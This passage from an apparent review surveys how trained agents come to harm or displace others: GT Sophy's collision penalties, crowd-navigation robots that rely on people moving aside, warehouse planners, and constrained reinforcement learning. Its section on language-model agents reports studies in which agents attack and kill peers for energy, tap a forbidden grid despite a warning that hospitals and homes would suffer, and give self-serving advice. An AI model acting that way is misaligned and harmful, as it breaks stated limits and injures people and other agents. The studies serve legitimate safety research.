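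People who watched or raced the program describe behaviour closer to removing opponents. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), in an internal test just over a week before the first match against top human players, its agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. That purpose for the crashes is the developers' interpretation, but it fits a reward for distance gained.

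In the first match, in July 2021, GT Sophy also forced human drivers to yield. In the magazine article *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, the driver Takuma Miyazono says that GT Sophy sometimes pushed the humans off the track in corners, so they had to hold back there. They lost time even when there was no collision, so a count of collisions would have missed part of the harm.

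### Too aggressive or too timid

Wurman and colleagues found on Sarthe that simply raising the penalty for any collision made GT Sophy very timid. To see why, suppose an overtaking attempt is worth 10 points and carries a 5% risk of contact even if GT Sophy drives perfectly, because the other driver may do something unexpected. A 100-point penalty lowers the attempt's expected value by 5 points, so overtaking is still worthwhile. A 300-point penalty lowers it by 15, so the best choice is to stay behind. Driving more considerately wouldn't remove this risk, so GT Sophy can only avoid it by keeping away from other cars.

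Wurman and colleagues tried to penalise GT Sophy only for collisions that were its fault, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The stewards' rules are ambiguous and depend on context, including how a collision affects the cars afterwards. For the final races, the researchers went back to penalising every collision and added further penalties for those that stewards were likely to consider unacceptable.

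GT Sophy's behaviour also depended on its opponents in training. When it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, it became too aggressive, and when it trained against an aggressive opponent, it became less competitive. When it trained only against copies of itself, it could run into the back of a human's car, because a human might brake slightly earlier before a corner than a copy would. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers.

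Penalties caused only some of GT Sophy's timidity. It slowed down in the July match even when the nearest car was too far ahead to be a danger, and on the last lap at Sarthe it braked and let a human driver past, which could have looked like courtesy. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces this behaviour to gaps in training. The program had rarely practised with a car 30 to 75 metres ahead, and it relied too heavily on a signal that showed only that a car was somewhere within 75 metres. Its training opponents had also been too weak to catch up once it passed them, so it had little experience of being overtaken.

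GT Sophy's team lost the first match by 86 points to 70. The researchers then changed the training situations, opponents, network and some details of the reward, and the team won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. Miyazono said that in the rematch GT Sophy left just enough room when two cars went into a corner side by side. It still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

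The better behaviour came from selection among trained policies as well as from the reward. During development, the team saved thousands of policies, filtered them by speed and collisions, and had a committee choose the most competitive and best-behaved candidates. Test drivers then raced against the finalists. The policy in the rematch was therefore not a typical result of training with these penalties.

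GT Sophy also learned to use its rivals without damaging them. A car that drives close behind another, in its slipstream, meets less air resistance and can use the extra speed to overtake. This counts as use, although the car in front may lose its place. The opportunity rarely arises by chance, so Wurman and colleagues set up training situations in which an opponent drove a suitable line ahead of GT Sophy. Without them, GT Sophy was worse at slipstream overtaking. A trained agent may therefore fail to use others in some way only because their behaviour during training never gave it the chance to learn.

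GT Sophy did not deliberately exploit the blind spots of human drivers. Wurman and colleagues explain that all its training opponents had full visibility. If it had trained against opponents that could not see behind them, it might have learned to approach in their blind spots.

### Later Gran Turismo agents

Later racing agents kept penalties for contact. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) describes an agent with two penalties for colliding with other cars. One rises with the square of the difference in speed between the cars, so it penalises a collision at a difference of 10 metres per second 100 times as much as one at a difference of 1. The other is a fixed amount for any contact. Without the fixed penalty, an agent driving alongside a rival at the same speed could lean on it and push it off the road with almost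 no penalty.

The article on GT Sophy quotes the drone-racing researcher Elia Kaufmann, who pointed out that people still had to judge which learned behaviour counted as good etiquette. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used AI models for much of that work. A language model wrote candidate reward functions from a written description of the task, and the system trained an agent on each of the most promising ones. A model that can interpret video then compared the agents in pairs, using race footage and driving data. After each round, one of the researchers commented on the best agent, and the language model used the comments to revise the reward. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy. With this method, people don't have to write a formula for sportsmanship by hand, but the agent still learns from whatever collision terms the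 language model puts in the reward. If the video model fails to recognise an unfair shove, the system may select a reward that encourages it.

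## Robots that learn to rely on others moving aside

In Gran Turismo, human drivers had to hold back in corners because GT Sophy might otherwise push them off the track. A robot can also gain from making people yield when it isn't racing them. If people in a busy hall step around it, it can drive straight to its destination without having to avoid them.

### Crowds that can and cannot see the robot

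Much of the research on robots in crowds uses CrowdNav, a simulator that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) built for *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. The robot and the people are discs on a flat floor. In the original scenes, people start at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side, so many of their routes cross near the middle. The robot observes everyone's position, velocity and size, but not where they are going. It earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 points for hitting someone. It also loses up to 0.1 points for each step it spends within 20 centimetres of a person.

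The simulated people follow a fixed rule, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), rather than learning. Under this rule, two people on a collision course each make part of the adjustment and rely on the other to make the rest. The experimenter chooses whether the robot is visible to them. People make way for a visible robot as they would for each other, but ignore an invisible one.

A visible robot could learn that driving towards people makes them move aside. The causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues would show this as a path from the robot's choice, through the pedestrian's decision, to the robot's return. Making the robot invisible to pedestrians removes the first arrow on that path. The robot then can't affect where anyone walks, so it can't increase its return by making people yield.

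Many researchers make the robot invisible to the simulated people during training, so the people don't move aside for it. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) write that this prevents the robot from learning aggressive behaviour that forces people to yield. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, call the setting ghost mode. They use it in training so that the robot has to learn to dodge, and switch it off in tests because real people do react to robots.

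These are reasons for a design choice, and neither paper tests them by comparing robots trained in ghost mode with robots trained among people who could see them. Chen and colleagues originally used the invisible robot for a different purpose, to test whether a robot could anticipate people's movements when its own presence did not affect them.

### Moving the robot to a different crowd

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies in both kinds of crowd and tested each policy in both. The simulated area was 12 metres square and held 20 people, and the robot could move at up to 1 metre per second. Each kind of training produced three policies, and each policy went through 1,250 tests in each crowd. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the robot hit someone.

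| Crowd in the test | Robot trained among people who ignored it | Robot trained among people who avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the robot | 2.93% | 49.52% |
| People avoid the robot | 0.08% | 0.93% |

Robots trained among people who made way for them seemed safe as long as people kept making way. When people stopped moving aside, these robots hit someone in almost half of the tests. Robots trained among people who ignored them hit someone in only about 3% of the same tests, so it was possible to cross the crowd safely. Those robots had even fewer collisions among people who avoided them, about three in 3,750 tests.

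*SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same method, reports the same figures. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the later one is not a replication.

During training, all these robots earned 10 points for reaching their goal and 2 points for every metre of progress towards it, and lost 20 points for hitting someone. Yao and colleagues also used constrained reinforcement learning to limit how far the robots intruded into the space around people and their predicted positions. Despite both measures, the robots trained in the yielding crowd depended on people to prevent collisions.

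The inequality from the corridor example shows how this can happen. Suppose driving straight at a person earns the robot half a point more than going round, because it arrives sooner. A collision loses it at least 30 points: the 20-point penalty plus the 10 points for arriving. Driving straight earns more on average as long as the chance that the person fails to move is below 1 in 60. If everyone in the training crowd always moves, that chance is zero, and no penalty is large enough to make the robot go round.

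The limit on intrusions has the same weakness. When people keep their distance from the robot, it can stay within the limit while doing little to avoid them.

A few inattentive people in the training crowd might not stop the robot learning to drive straight. If one person in 100 ignored the robot, driving straight would lose it 0.3 points on average, less than the 0.5 points it gained. If one in 50 did, the average loss would be 0.6 points, and going round would be better. Yao and colleagues point out that real crowds are mixed, since someone looking at a phone may not notice a robot.

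### Did the robots shift the burden, or just overfit?

Yao and colleagues describe their result as a failure to generalise, not as forced yielding. The policies may have overfitted, meaning that they learned habits that worked only in the crowd they trained in. This is a simpler explanation than an incentive to make people move. A robot that has met only people who dodge may never learn to dodge, even if it gains nothing by leaving the dodging to them.

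Other tests in the same paper give some idea of how much harm an unfamiliar crowd does in general. In those tests, people ignored the robot, as they had when its policies were trained.

| Change to the crowd | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.93% |
| One person in five can move at 2 metres per second | 12.75% |
| People walk in tight groups | 5.71% |
| People follow a different walking rule | 1.04% |

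None of these changes had nearly as large an effect as removing people's avoidance. The comparison is rough, though, because the first change made only four of the 20 people faster, whereas all 20 stopped avoiding the robot in the cross-test. The policies trained among people who ignored them may also be more adaptable in general. A more informative test would place the robots from the yielding crowd among faster people who still made way. If the robots coped with the speed and failed only when people stopped yielding, general overfitting would be a poor explanation for the failure.

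Robots trained among people who ignored them, by contrast, had fewer collisions when moved to a crowd that made way. If any change of crowd confused these policies, those robots should have done worse. The result is only mild evidence against overfitting, because a crowd that avoids the robot is easier for almost any policy.

The two explanations can both be true. A robot trained in a crowd that yields gains little from practising avoidance, so it may stay bad at it. Either way, it relies on people to prevent collisions, and anyone who fails to notice it is at risk. The cross-test doesn't show whether people's yielding also let the robot reach its goal sooner while they took longer routes.

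Researchers could measure this by running the same scene with and without the robot and recording how much further each person walks when it is there. SACSoN, a method for training robots to disturb people as little as possible, is based on a similar comparison. If robots trained in the yielding crowd arrived sooner than the others and caused longer detours, they would have left more of the work of avoiding collisions to people. Yao and colleagues report only the robots' success and collision rates for the cross-test.

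Another of their experiments suggests that a robot can reach its goal faster by intruding more on people. When they raised the limit on intrusions from 0.4 to 1.2, in the units of their cost function, the robot's average time to its goal fell from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds. The share of time it spent in places where people were about to walk rose from 2.7% to 7.3%, and its collision rate rose from 2.8% to 6.2%. If people had stepped aside, the robot might have taken the same short cuts with fewer collisions.

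### Why the original results looked the same

The original CrowdNav experiments seem at first to contradict the cross-test. Chen and colleagues ran 500 tests in each setting and described the learned policies' results as similar. The table includes their two methods, SARL and LM-SARL, two earlier learning methods, and a robot that followed the ORCA rule without learning.

| Robot's method | Collisions when invisible | Collisions when visible |
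|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 57% | 0% |
| CADRL | 22% | 3% |
| LSTM-RL | 3% | 2% |
| SARL | 0% | 1% |
| LM-SARL | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues left the penalty for coming too close out of the invisible setting, so they evidently trained separate policies for each setting. Each policy then faced the kind of crowd it had trained in. The results of Yao and colleagues also look similar, 2.93% and 0.93%, if we compare only robots that stayed in the kind of crowd they trained in. The large failure appeared only when they moved a robot from a yielding crowd to one that did not yield, and Chen and colleagues report no such test. A laboratory that trained and tested its robots among people who make way could find very few collisions and miss the problem.

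The original results give some evidence against a strong incentive to force people aside. The LM-SARL robot took 10.59 seconds on average among people who made way and 10.46 seconds among people who did not. If it had gained much from making people yield, it should have been faster among those who made way. But the visible robot also lost points for coming within 20 centimetres of anyone, which may have cancelled out the time it gained.

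A robot can depend on others moving aside without learning to do so through reward. Designers wrote this dependence into the ORCA robot's rule, which relies on people to make part of the adjustment. When people could not see the robot, they never made their part.

CADRL did learn, but it considered only one person at a time, and Chen and colleagues blame this for its frequent collisions when people could not see it. When people could see it, they avoided it, which made up for most of that weakness. A collision rate measured among people who make way therefore reflects their skill as well as the robot's.

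### What ghost mode does not teach

Making the robot invisible to people during training keeps it from learning to rely on them moving aside, but doesn't teach it to yield. Vaglio and colleagues therefore added a reward for yielding. The robot gained points for stopping when a person was within 1.5 metres and inside a 90-degree sector ahead of it, and lost points for driving on. In the tests, people could see the robot, and the researchers measured how often it was stationary or nearly stationary when someone was in that sector.

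The robot trained with PPO, the algorithm that produced the best robot, stopped in 32.4% of these situations. Robots trained with two other algorithms stopped in 14.8% and 5.2%. A robot can also avoid someone by steering round them, so these low figures don't show that the robots forced people aside. In trials with five or six people in real buildings, Vaglio and colleagues saw the robot avoid people in advance and stop only when someone blocked every way past. One conventional planner stopped more often, in 64.5% of these situations, but it ran out of time in a fifth of its tests, so some of those stops were probably the robot freezing rather than giving way.

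Ghost mode also can't make up for a poor model of people's bodies. The robot's laser scanner was at ankle height, so it detected only legs. Vaglio and colleagues trained one version in a simulator that represented each person as a disc, then tested it among people with separate moving feet. Although these people could see the robot and react to it, active collisions, which include collisions with fixed obstacles, ended 24.5% of its tests, compared with 3.3% for the version trained with feet.

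The collision penalties in this study depended on who seemed to be at fault. If the robot was moving and hit someone in the sector ahead of it, it lost 50 points. If it was almost stationary, or the person was outside that sector, it lost only 3.5. A robot that cut across someone's path and was hit on its side would therefore get the smaller penalty. Wurman and colleagues tried a similar rule, penalising GT Sophy only for collisions that were its fault, and it became too aggressive.

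There is no clear sign that the robots learned to use this loophole. For the three main policies, the less serious kind of contact ended between 0.9% and 1.6% of tests. But people could swerve in these tests, and these percentages don't count the times a swerve prevented contact.

### Planners that push obstacles aside on purpose

Some robots are designed to move obstacles. In navigation among movable obstacles, a field that Stilman and colleagues formulated in 2005, a robot looks for the way to its goal that takes the least effort, and may push or carry objects out of the way. It usually does this by searching through possible plans, not by learning from reward. Renault, Saraydaryan and Simonin (2019) review the field in *Towards S-NAMO*.

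The planner they build on first finds the best route that touches nothing. Then, for each movable object in turn, it works out a plan to go to the object, push it in a straight line until a new gap opens, and continue to the goal. It keeps this plan only if the total distance, time or energy, whichever is being minimised, is lower than for the best plan so far.

In the corridor example, the long way round takes 12 steps and pushing takes 7. A planner that counted only steps would push any obstacle that its map listed as movable. Most of this research treats each object as either movable or not. Designers label the objects, or the robot classifies them by recognising them or trying to move them. A robot that classified objects by trying to move them would probably count a light machine on wheels as movable.

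Renault and colleagues found that researchers in this field normally assume the robot is the only autonomous agent present. None of the work they reviewed dealt with people or with objects that move by themselves. This limits where the planners are suitable, but it is not evidence that they would treat a peer well or badly. A designer who used one in a shared corridor would have to add a way to tell a peer from a box.

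In the socially aware version that Renault and colleagues propose, the robot should move only objects that people would accept it moving, leave them where they cause little disturbance, and act in a way that is safe and comfortable for people nearby. For example, it might be acceptable to push a box along a corridor but not to leave it in front of a fire exit. If the robot has not yet identified an object, its plan must include a place where it can look at the object before pushing it.

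Renault and colleagues' first version covers only which objects the robot moves and where it leaves them. It is meant for cases like a robot cleaning while people are away, so it protects people who come back later but not a peer that is in the way now. For direct encounters, they suggest that the robot could ask people to let it pass. This still gets people to move, but they can refuse, which they can't do if the robot shoves them.

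### Robots that make way for each other

Warehouses are different because one planning system can control every robot. The planner treats the floor as a network of places, each with room for one robot, and has to get every robot to its own destination. In tight spaces, some robots have to move out of the way of others, and two well-known planning methods are designed to make them do so.

Push and Swap plans for one robot at a time, in order of priority. The robot follows its shortest path, and if a lower-priority robot is in the way, the planner moves that robot into an empty place. If the robot in the way has higher priority, the planner takes both to a junction, swaps them there, and then reverses the other moves it made to create room. Despite the name, the robots drive themselves and never touch.

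Priority inheritance with backtracking plans the robots' moves one step at a time. Suppose robot A has the highest priority and is trying to move to where robot B is standing. B temporarily inherits A's priority and chooses its next place before the other robots. If B tries to move to where robot C is standing, C inherits the priority too. If C can move into an empty bay, all three move together. If C has nowhere to go, the planner works back along the chain, trying other moves for B and then for A. A robot's priority rises until it reaches its destination and then drops, so a robot that makes way now will later have others make way for it.

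A robot that makes way for another loses time, but it need not be worse off overall. Suppose B loses 2 steps by letting A through, compared with staying where it was, and A avoids a 5-step detour. If they meet again with their priorities reversed, B saves 5 steps and A loses 2, so each finishes 3 steps ahead. A robot that always had the lower priority would lose 2 steps at every meeting, so by the same comparison the arrangement would harm it.

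The planner also accounts for every robot's destination, whereas a robot in a simulated crowd earns the same reward whether or not the people who stepped aside reach their goals. In the warehouse, B also receives an instruction to move before A arrives, so avoiding a collision doesn't depend on B detecting A and predicting its path.

This works only if every robot follows the plan. B may have broken down, or it may belong to another company and never receive the instruction. If A drives forward assuming B has left, it will hit B for the same reason that the robots from the yielding crowd hit people who ignored them. The system can prevent this by checking that B's place is empty before A enters. If B is still there, A has to wait or take another route, so the delay falls on A.

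## Language-model agents competing to survive

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and that a company has then trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Agents built on these models differ from warehouse planners, which follow rules that engineers wrote, and from racing drones, which follow policies learned from reward. At each step, researchers send the model a written description of a simulated world and the available actions, and the simulator carries out the action the model writes back. The outcome doesn't change the model, and it has no record of earlier steps unless the researchers include them in the next prompt.

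Nobody has trained these agents on the simulated task, so they can't have learned to attack because attacking raised their return. They may attack because their training text included stories about famine or descriptions of games in which killing is normal, or because the wording of the prompt suggests it. If they hold back, it may be because of safety training. Such experiments can show that language-model agents harm one another in certain situations, but not that a reward for energy would teach an agent to do so.

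### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foraging on a grid. Moving one cell used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. Reaching an energy source provided 50, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, reproduce and share energy. The researchers told them that they could "attack and kill other agents" nearby to take their energy, but gave them no goal, not even survival.

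In the larger runs, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, but GPT-4.1-mini agents did not. Masumori and Ikegami give exact attack rates only for a much harsher test, in which two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

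| Model | Attack | Attack when told it is a game | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and one that immediately killed its neighbour and took all its energy would last about 40. Both would eventually die, but they could see only a few cells and didn't know there was nothing to find. One agent announced its attack by saying "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The attack is harmful use because the attacker wants the victim's energy, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents that tag rivals in Gathering gain from the rival's absence.

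The evidence is thin. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, so each may come from only six trials, although the paper doesn't say how many were run. The two tests differ in population as well as scarcity, so they don't show how the attack rate rises as energy runs short.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival instincts from human writing, but another of their experiments makes it less likely that a single instinct leads models both to avoid death and to kill others. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in only a third of trials, but it never attacked in the two-agent test. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, yet attacked in half of its two-agent trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so larger models weren't always more aggressive, contrary to what the paper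 suggests.

### Does naming the attack suggest it?

For the game condition, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game," and kept the rules about energy the same. If each condition had six trials, GPT-4o attacked in five without the sentence and in one with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text describes a change in the opposite direction from the one in its table.

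Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's lower attack rate as a sign that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct, not strategic play. But the model may instead have associated the added sentence with a different kind of story. Either way, a model's attack rate under one prompt is a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

Naming the attack in the prompt could matter more than the sentence about the game. An agent in Gathering has to learn by trial and error that firing its beam leaves more apples for itself, but Masumori and Ikegami's agents learned from the prompt that they could kill and what they would gain by it. The form they filled in at every step also had a line for naming a target to attack, next to a line for sharing.

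The researchers found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate", so the word "kill" probably did not cause the attacks. However, all three versions still named attacking as an option. Naming it was not enough by itself to cause attacks, because GPT-4.1 received the same prompt and never attacked. A better test would keep the attack option but tell agents that a victim's energy disappears, so they would gain nothing by attacking. If GPT-4o attacked just as often, the prompt's mention of attacking would explain its behaviour better than the energy gain would.

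In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to gather food on a shared grid. Attacking damaged another agent and used up one of the attacker's trading tokens, and the description of the action mentioned no gain. The agents still attacked 76 and 85 times in two 60-turn runs where each agent needed 2 units of food per turn. The peaceful results for two other Claude models in the Sugarscape-style test therefore don't extend to every Claude model and every prompt.

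There were only 19 attacks when each agent needed 7 units per turn, mostly because agents died sooner. Attacks fell only from about 12% to 9% of all actions. In a variant where agents needed only 2 units per turn and could also reproduce and send messages, no agent attacked. That was a single run on a smaller grid, so it doesn't show which change accounted for the lack of attacks.

The available actions also affect the kind of harm agents can do. In *TerraLingua* (2026), another world where agents die when their energy reaches zero, an agent could take a little energy at a time. One took 5 units from a neighbour, then 5 more, and started a log of "mutual energy theft".

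### A forbidden source of power

Agents can also survive at the expense of people outside the group. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models in a 13-turn simulation. Each run had four agents using the same model. Their instructions made survival the primary goal, unlike those in the Sugarscape-style study. Each agent used 1 unit of power per turn and could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or take 10 from a forbidden city grid. The prompt included a warning that tapping the grid would harm humans by taking power from hospitals and homes.

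The people harmed appeared only in the warning. The simulation didn't model them, and they were not the agent's peers. In the scenario the warning described, the harm is a side effect, like the harm caused by the robot that hoarded batteries.

The table gives the average number of taps per run, over ten runs, for eight of the models. When power was plentiful, each agent started with 30 units. When it was scarce, each started with 10 and the battery held another 10.

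| Model | Taps, power plentiful | Taps, power scarce | Agents surviving, power scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

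Scarcity increased tapping in some models, but the need to survive can't explain most of it. An agent needed 12.5 units to last the run, so one that started with 30 didn't need to tap. A single tap per agent would have been more than enough even when power was scarce, but Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tapped nine times each on average.

The models that left the grid alone didn't look after their peers either. When power was scarce, each of the four agents lacked 2.5 units, and an equal split of the battery would have supplied this and kept them all alive. An agent that drew 5 units took two agents' shares. Fewer than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents survived, and they never gave each other power. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included a warning against getting stuck in endless negotiation.

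Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to reduce tapping in two of the worst models. After an agent tapped the grid, the program added a line to its next few prompts stating that the agent felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. It added a different line, describing satisfaction, after agents shared power or met at a discussion table. When power was scarce, the two lines together cut taps per run from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Most of the reduction came from the guilt line. With only the satisfaction line, Gemini still tapped 33.1 times per run and Qwen 20.3 times.

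A simpler method, putting similar statements about guilt and satisfaction in the prompt from the start, worked about as well for Gemini, whose agents tapped 8.5 times per run. Qwen's agents still tapped 20.8 times. Some agents given these statements planned to tap first and make amends later.

Qwen did best when the program also kept a written record of each tap and the guilt that followed. The total fell to 3.9 taps, or about one per agent. The guilt line appears only after an agent has tapped the grid, so it can discourage a second tap but not the first. These results don't show that the models felt anything, because the researchers changed only the text the models received.

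### Cooperation, sabotage and bad advice

The wording of a goal can also make agents more generous. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) placed five small models in a shared economy where every word they generated used energy. Agents earned energy by answering test questions and shut down when they ran out. They could restart only if another agent donated energy to them.

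In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated. When the goal was the group's total energy, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which ran out of energy most often. The most generous agent ran out in two of the five runs, but never when pursuing its own energy.

Hansen and colleagues also tested whether agents would sabotage each other. An agent could use 10 units to make one of the day's questions worthless to anyone who answered it. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only when its goal was its own energy. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage would seldom have benefited even a completely selfish agent. It took up the agent's turn, so the agent lost the chance to earn 200 to 800 units and gained nothing directly.

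Before choosing their actions, agents could advise each other on what to do without using up a turn. Those pursuing their own energy more often advised several others to attempt the same question, while planning something else for themselves. Agents who answered the same question correctly had to split the reward, so following this advice could reduce an agent's income. Hansen and colleagues treat this pattern as a subtle sign of self-serving behaviour, but caution that such recommendations are not always irrational.

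In a simulated hunter-gatherer society, aggression often did not help the aggressors. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) started each run with eight agents that could gather plants, hunt together, share, rob and fight. Two cared only about themselves, two about their relatives, two about those who cooperated in return, and two about everyone. Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for those who cared about everyone.

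Killings were rare and occurred when food was scarce. Selfish agents attacked one another as competitors, and agents loyal to their relatives sometimes attacked selfish ones first. But the researchers assigned each agent's moral outlook in its prompt, so the study shows how selfish agents fare among cooperative ones, not whether a language model is selfish to begin with. The advantage also depended on conditions. When food was plentiful and moral types were visible, selfish agents lasted in 2 of 8 runs, as did agents who returned cooperation.

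### Newer models and models with bodies

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Emergence AI tested some newer ones in Emergence World, which Fortune (2026) describes as five 15-day simulations. Four used a single model each and the fifth used a mixture. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes and all survived.

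IFLScience quotes company figures of 683 crimes in the Gemini 3 Flash world and 183 in the Grok 4.1 Fast world, which ended after about four days. Both worlds averaged roughly 46 crimes a day, yet all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died. The GPT-5 Mini world had only two crimes, but Gizmodo reports that all ten agents died within a week because they neglected their own survival. The number of crimes is therefore a poor guide to how many agents die. With one run per model, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

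There seems to be no published test in which language models control competing robots that can push, block or strike one another. The closest experiments with models from 2026 involve robots working near people or following dangerous instructions. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), six models controlled a real two-armed robot and were told to do things such as put a can of compressed air on a burner. The user asks for the harm, so the test measures whether the models obey, not whether they would hurt another agent to get something they needed.

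Results from text-based worlds may not hold for robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) finds that models that refuse a request in text do not reliably refuse it when controlling a robot. A model that never attacks on a written grid might likewise behave differently when it controls a robot's arms.

*LEASH* (2026) studies a safety system for robots controlled by language models. In simulation, a robot controlled by GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people, but some of the harm came from unstable movement rather than unsafe decisions.

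## Penalties and reward terms that count harm to others

Designers can protect other agents by changing the reward an agent is trained to maximise, as the developers of GT Sophy did when they penalised it for collisions. Different ways of changing the reward can lead to very different behaviour when the agent has a lot to gain from causing harm.

### A price for each harm

An agent trained with a penalty for harm will still cause harm if doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. In the corridor, a penalty of 10 was enough to protect a peer that would soon drive off, but not one that had broken down.

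A penalty for specific harms doesn't discourage harms that nobody listed. A robot that loses points only for denting another robot can still shut that robot in a side room or make it miss a delivery without losing any. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced the grid of living cells that Burden and colleagues later used. They left the green cells out of the reward to test whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody told it about. A very simple penalty for changing the environment produced safe behaviour only in limited situations.

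### A limit that adjusts the price

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers set a budget for harm. They define a separate cost, such as 1 for each damaged peer, and a limit d on its expected total. The agent then has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return of the policy π and J_C is its expected total cost. The most common method combines the two into one quantity, J_R − λ(J_C − d). The multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost, but the designers don't fix it. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives the usual rule for adjusting it after each round of training:

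new λ = max{0, λ + η(J_C − d)}

Here η sets how fast λ changes. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it.

Suppose a peer that will leave after three steps blocks the corridor in 30% of deliveries, a broken-down peer blocks it in 10%, and the corridor is otherwise empty. The designers allow an average of 0.025 damaged peers per delivery. At first λ is 0 and the robot pushes every peer it meets, so it damages 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 peers per delivery. With η = 10, λ rises by 0.75 each round. After 11 rounds λ reaches 8.25, and the robot starts waiting for the peers that will leave. It still pushes the broken-down ones, because doing so earns more reward, after the penalty, until λ exceeds 20. It now damages 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 peers per delivery, which equals the limit, so λ stops rising.

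The robot has used its whole damage allowance on the machines least able to get out of the way, because damaging them gains it the most reward per peer. The limit has an advantage over a fixed penalty, since λ would have kept rising if deliveries had been worth more. But the limit holds only under the conditions of training. If broken-down machines later become three times as common, the trained policy will damage 0.075 peers per delivery, three times the limit.

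If designers set the limit to zero, λ never falls, and it rises each time the robot damages a peer until the robot takes the detour or refuses the job. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of zero on the number of times robots come too close to each other, but it caps λ to study the trade-off between safety and how well the robots cover an area. Once λ reaches its cap, it acts as a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. With a cap of 10, the corridor robot would go on pushing broken-down machines.

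*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that an agent can break a safety rule at particular steps and still keep its expected total cost below the limit. Agents also tend to use up whatever the limit allows. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the average cost on two tasks was zero early in training, then grew as the policy used more of the allowed cost to gain reward. On one of the tasks, it exceeded the limit for a while before falling back.

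### What the multi-robot experiments tested

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended constrained learning to several agents. The agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. One of the paper's two methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses multipliers. The other, MACPO, restricts each policy update so that the policy's estimated cost stays within the limit. In simulation, both methods quickly learned to stay within the limits, while three methods that ignored the costs mostly exceeded them. The best of those three earned at least as much reward as the constrained methods on every task.

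Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their procedure stays within the limits in every round, but the working algorithms only approximate it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee that hard safety constraints are met.

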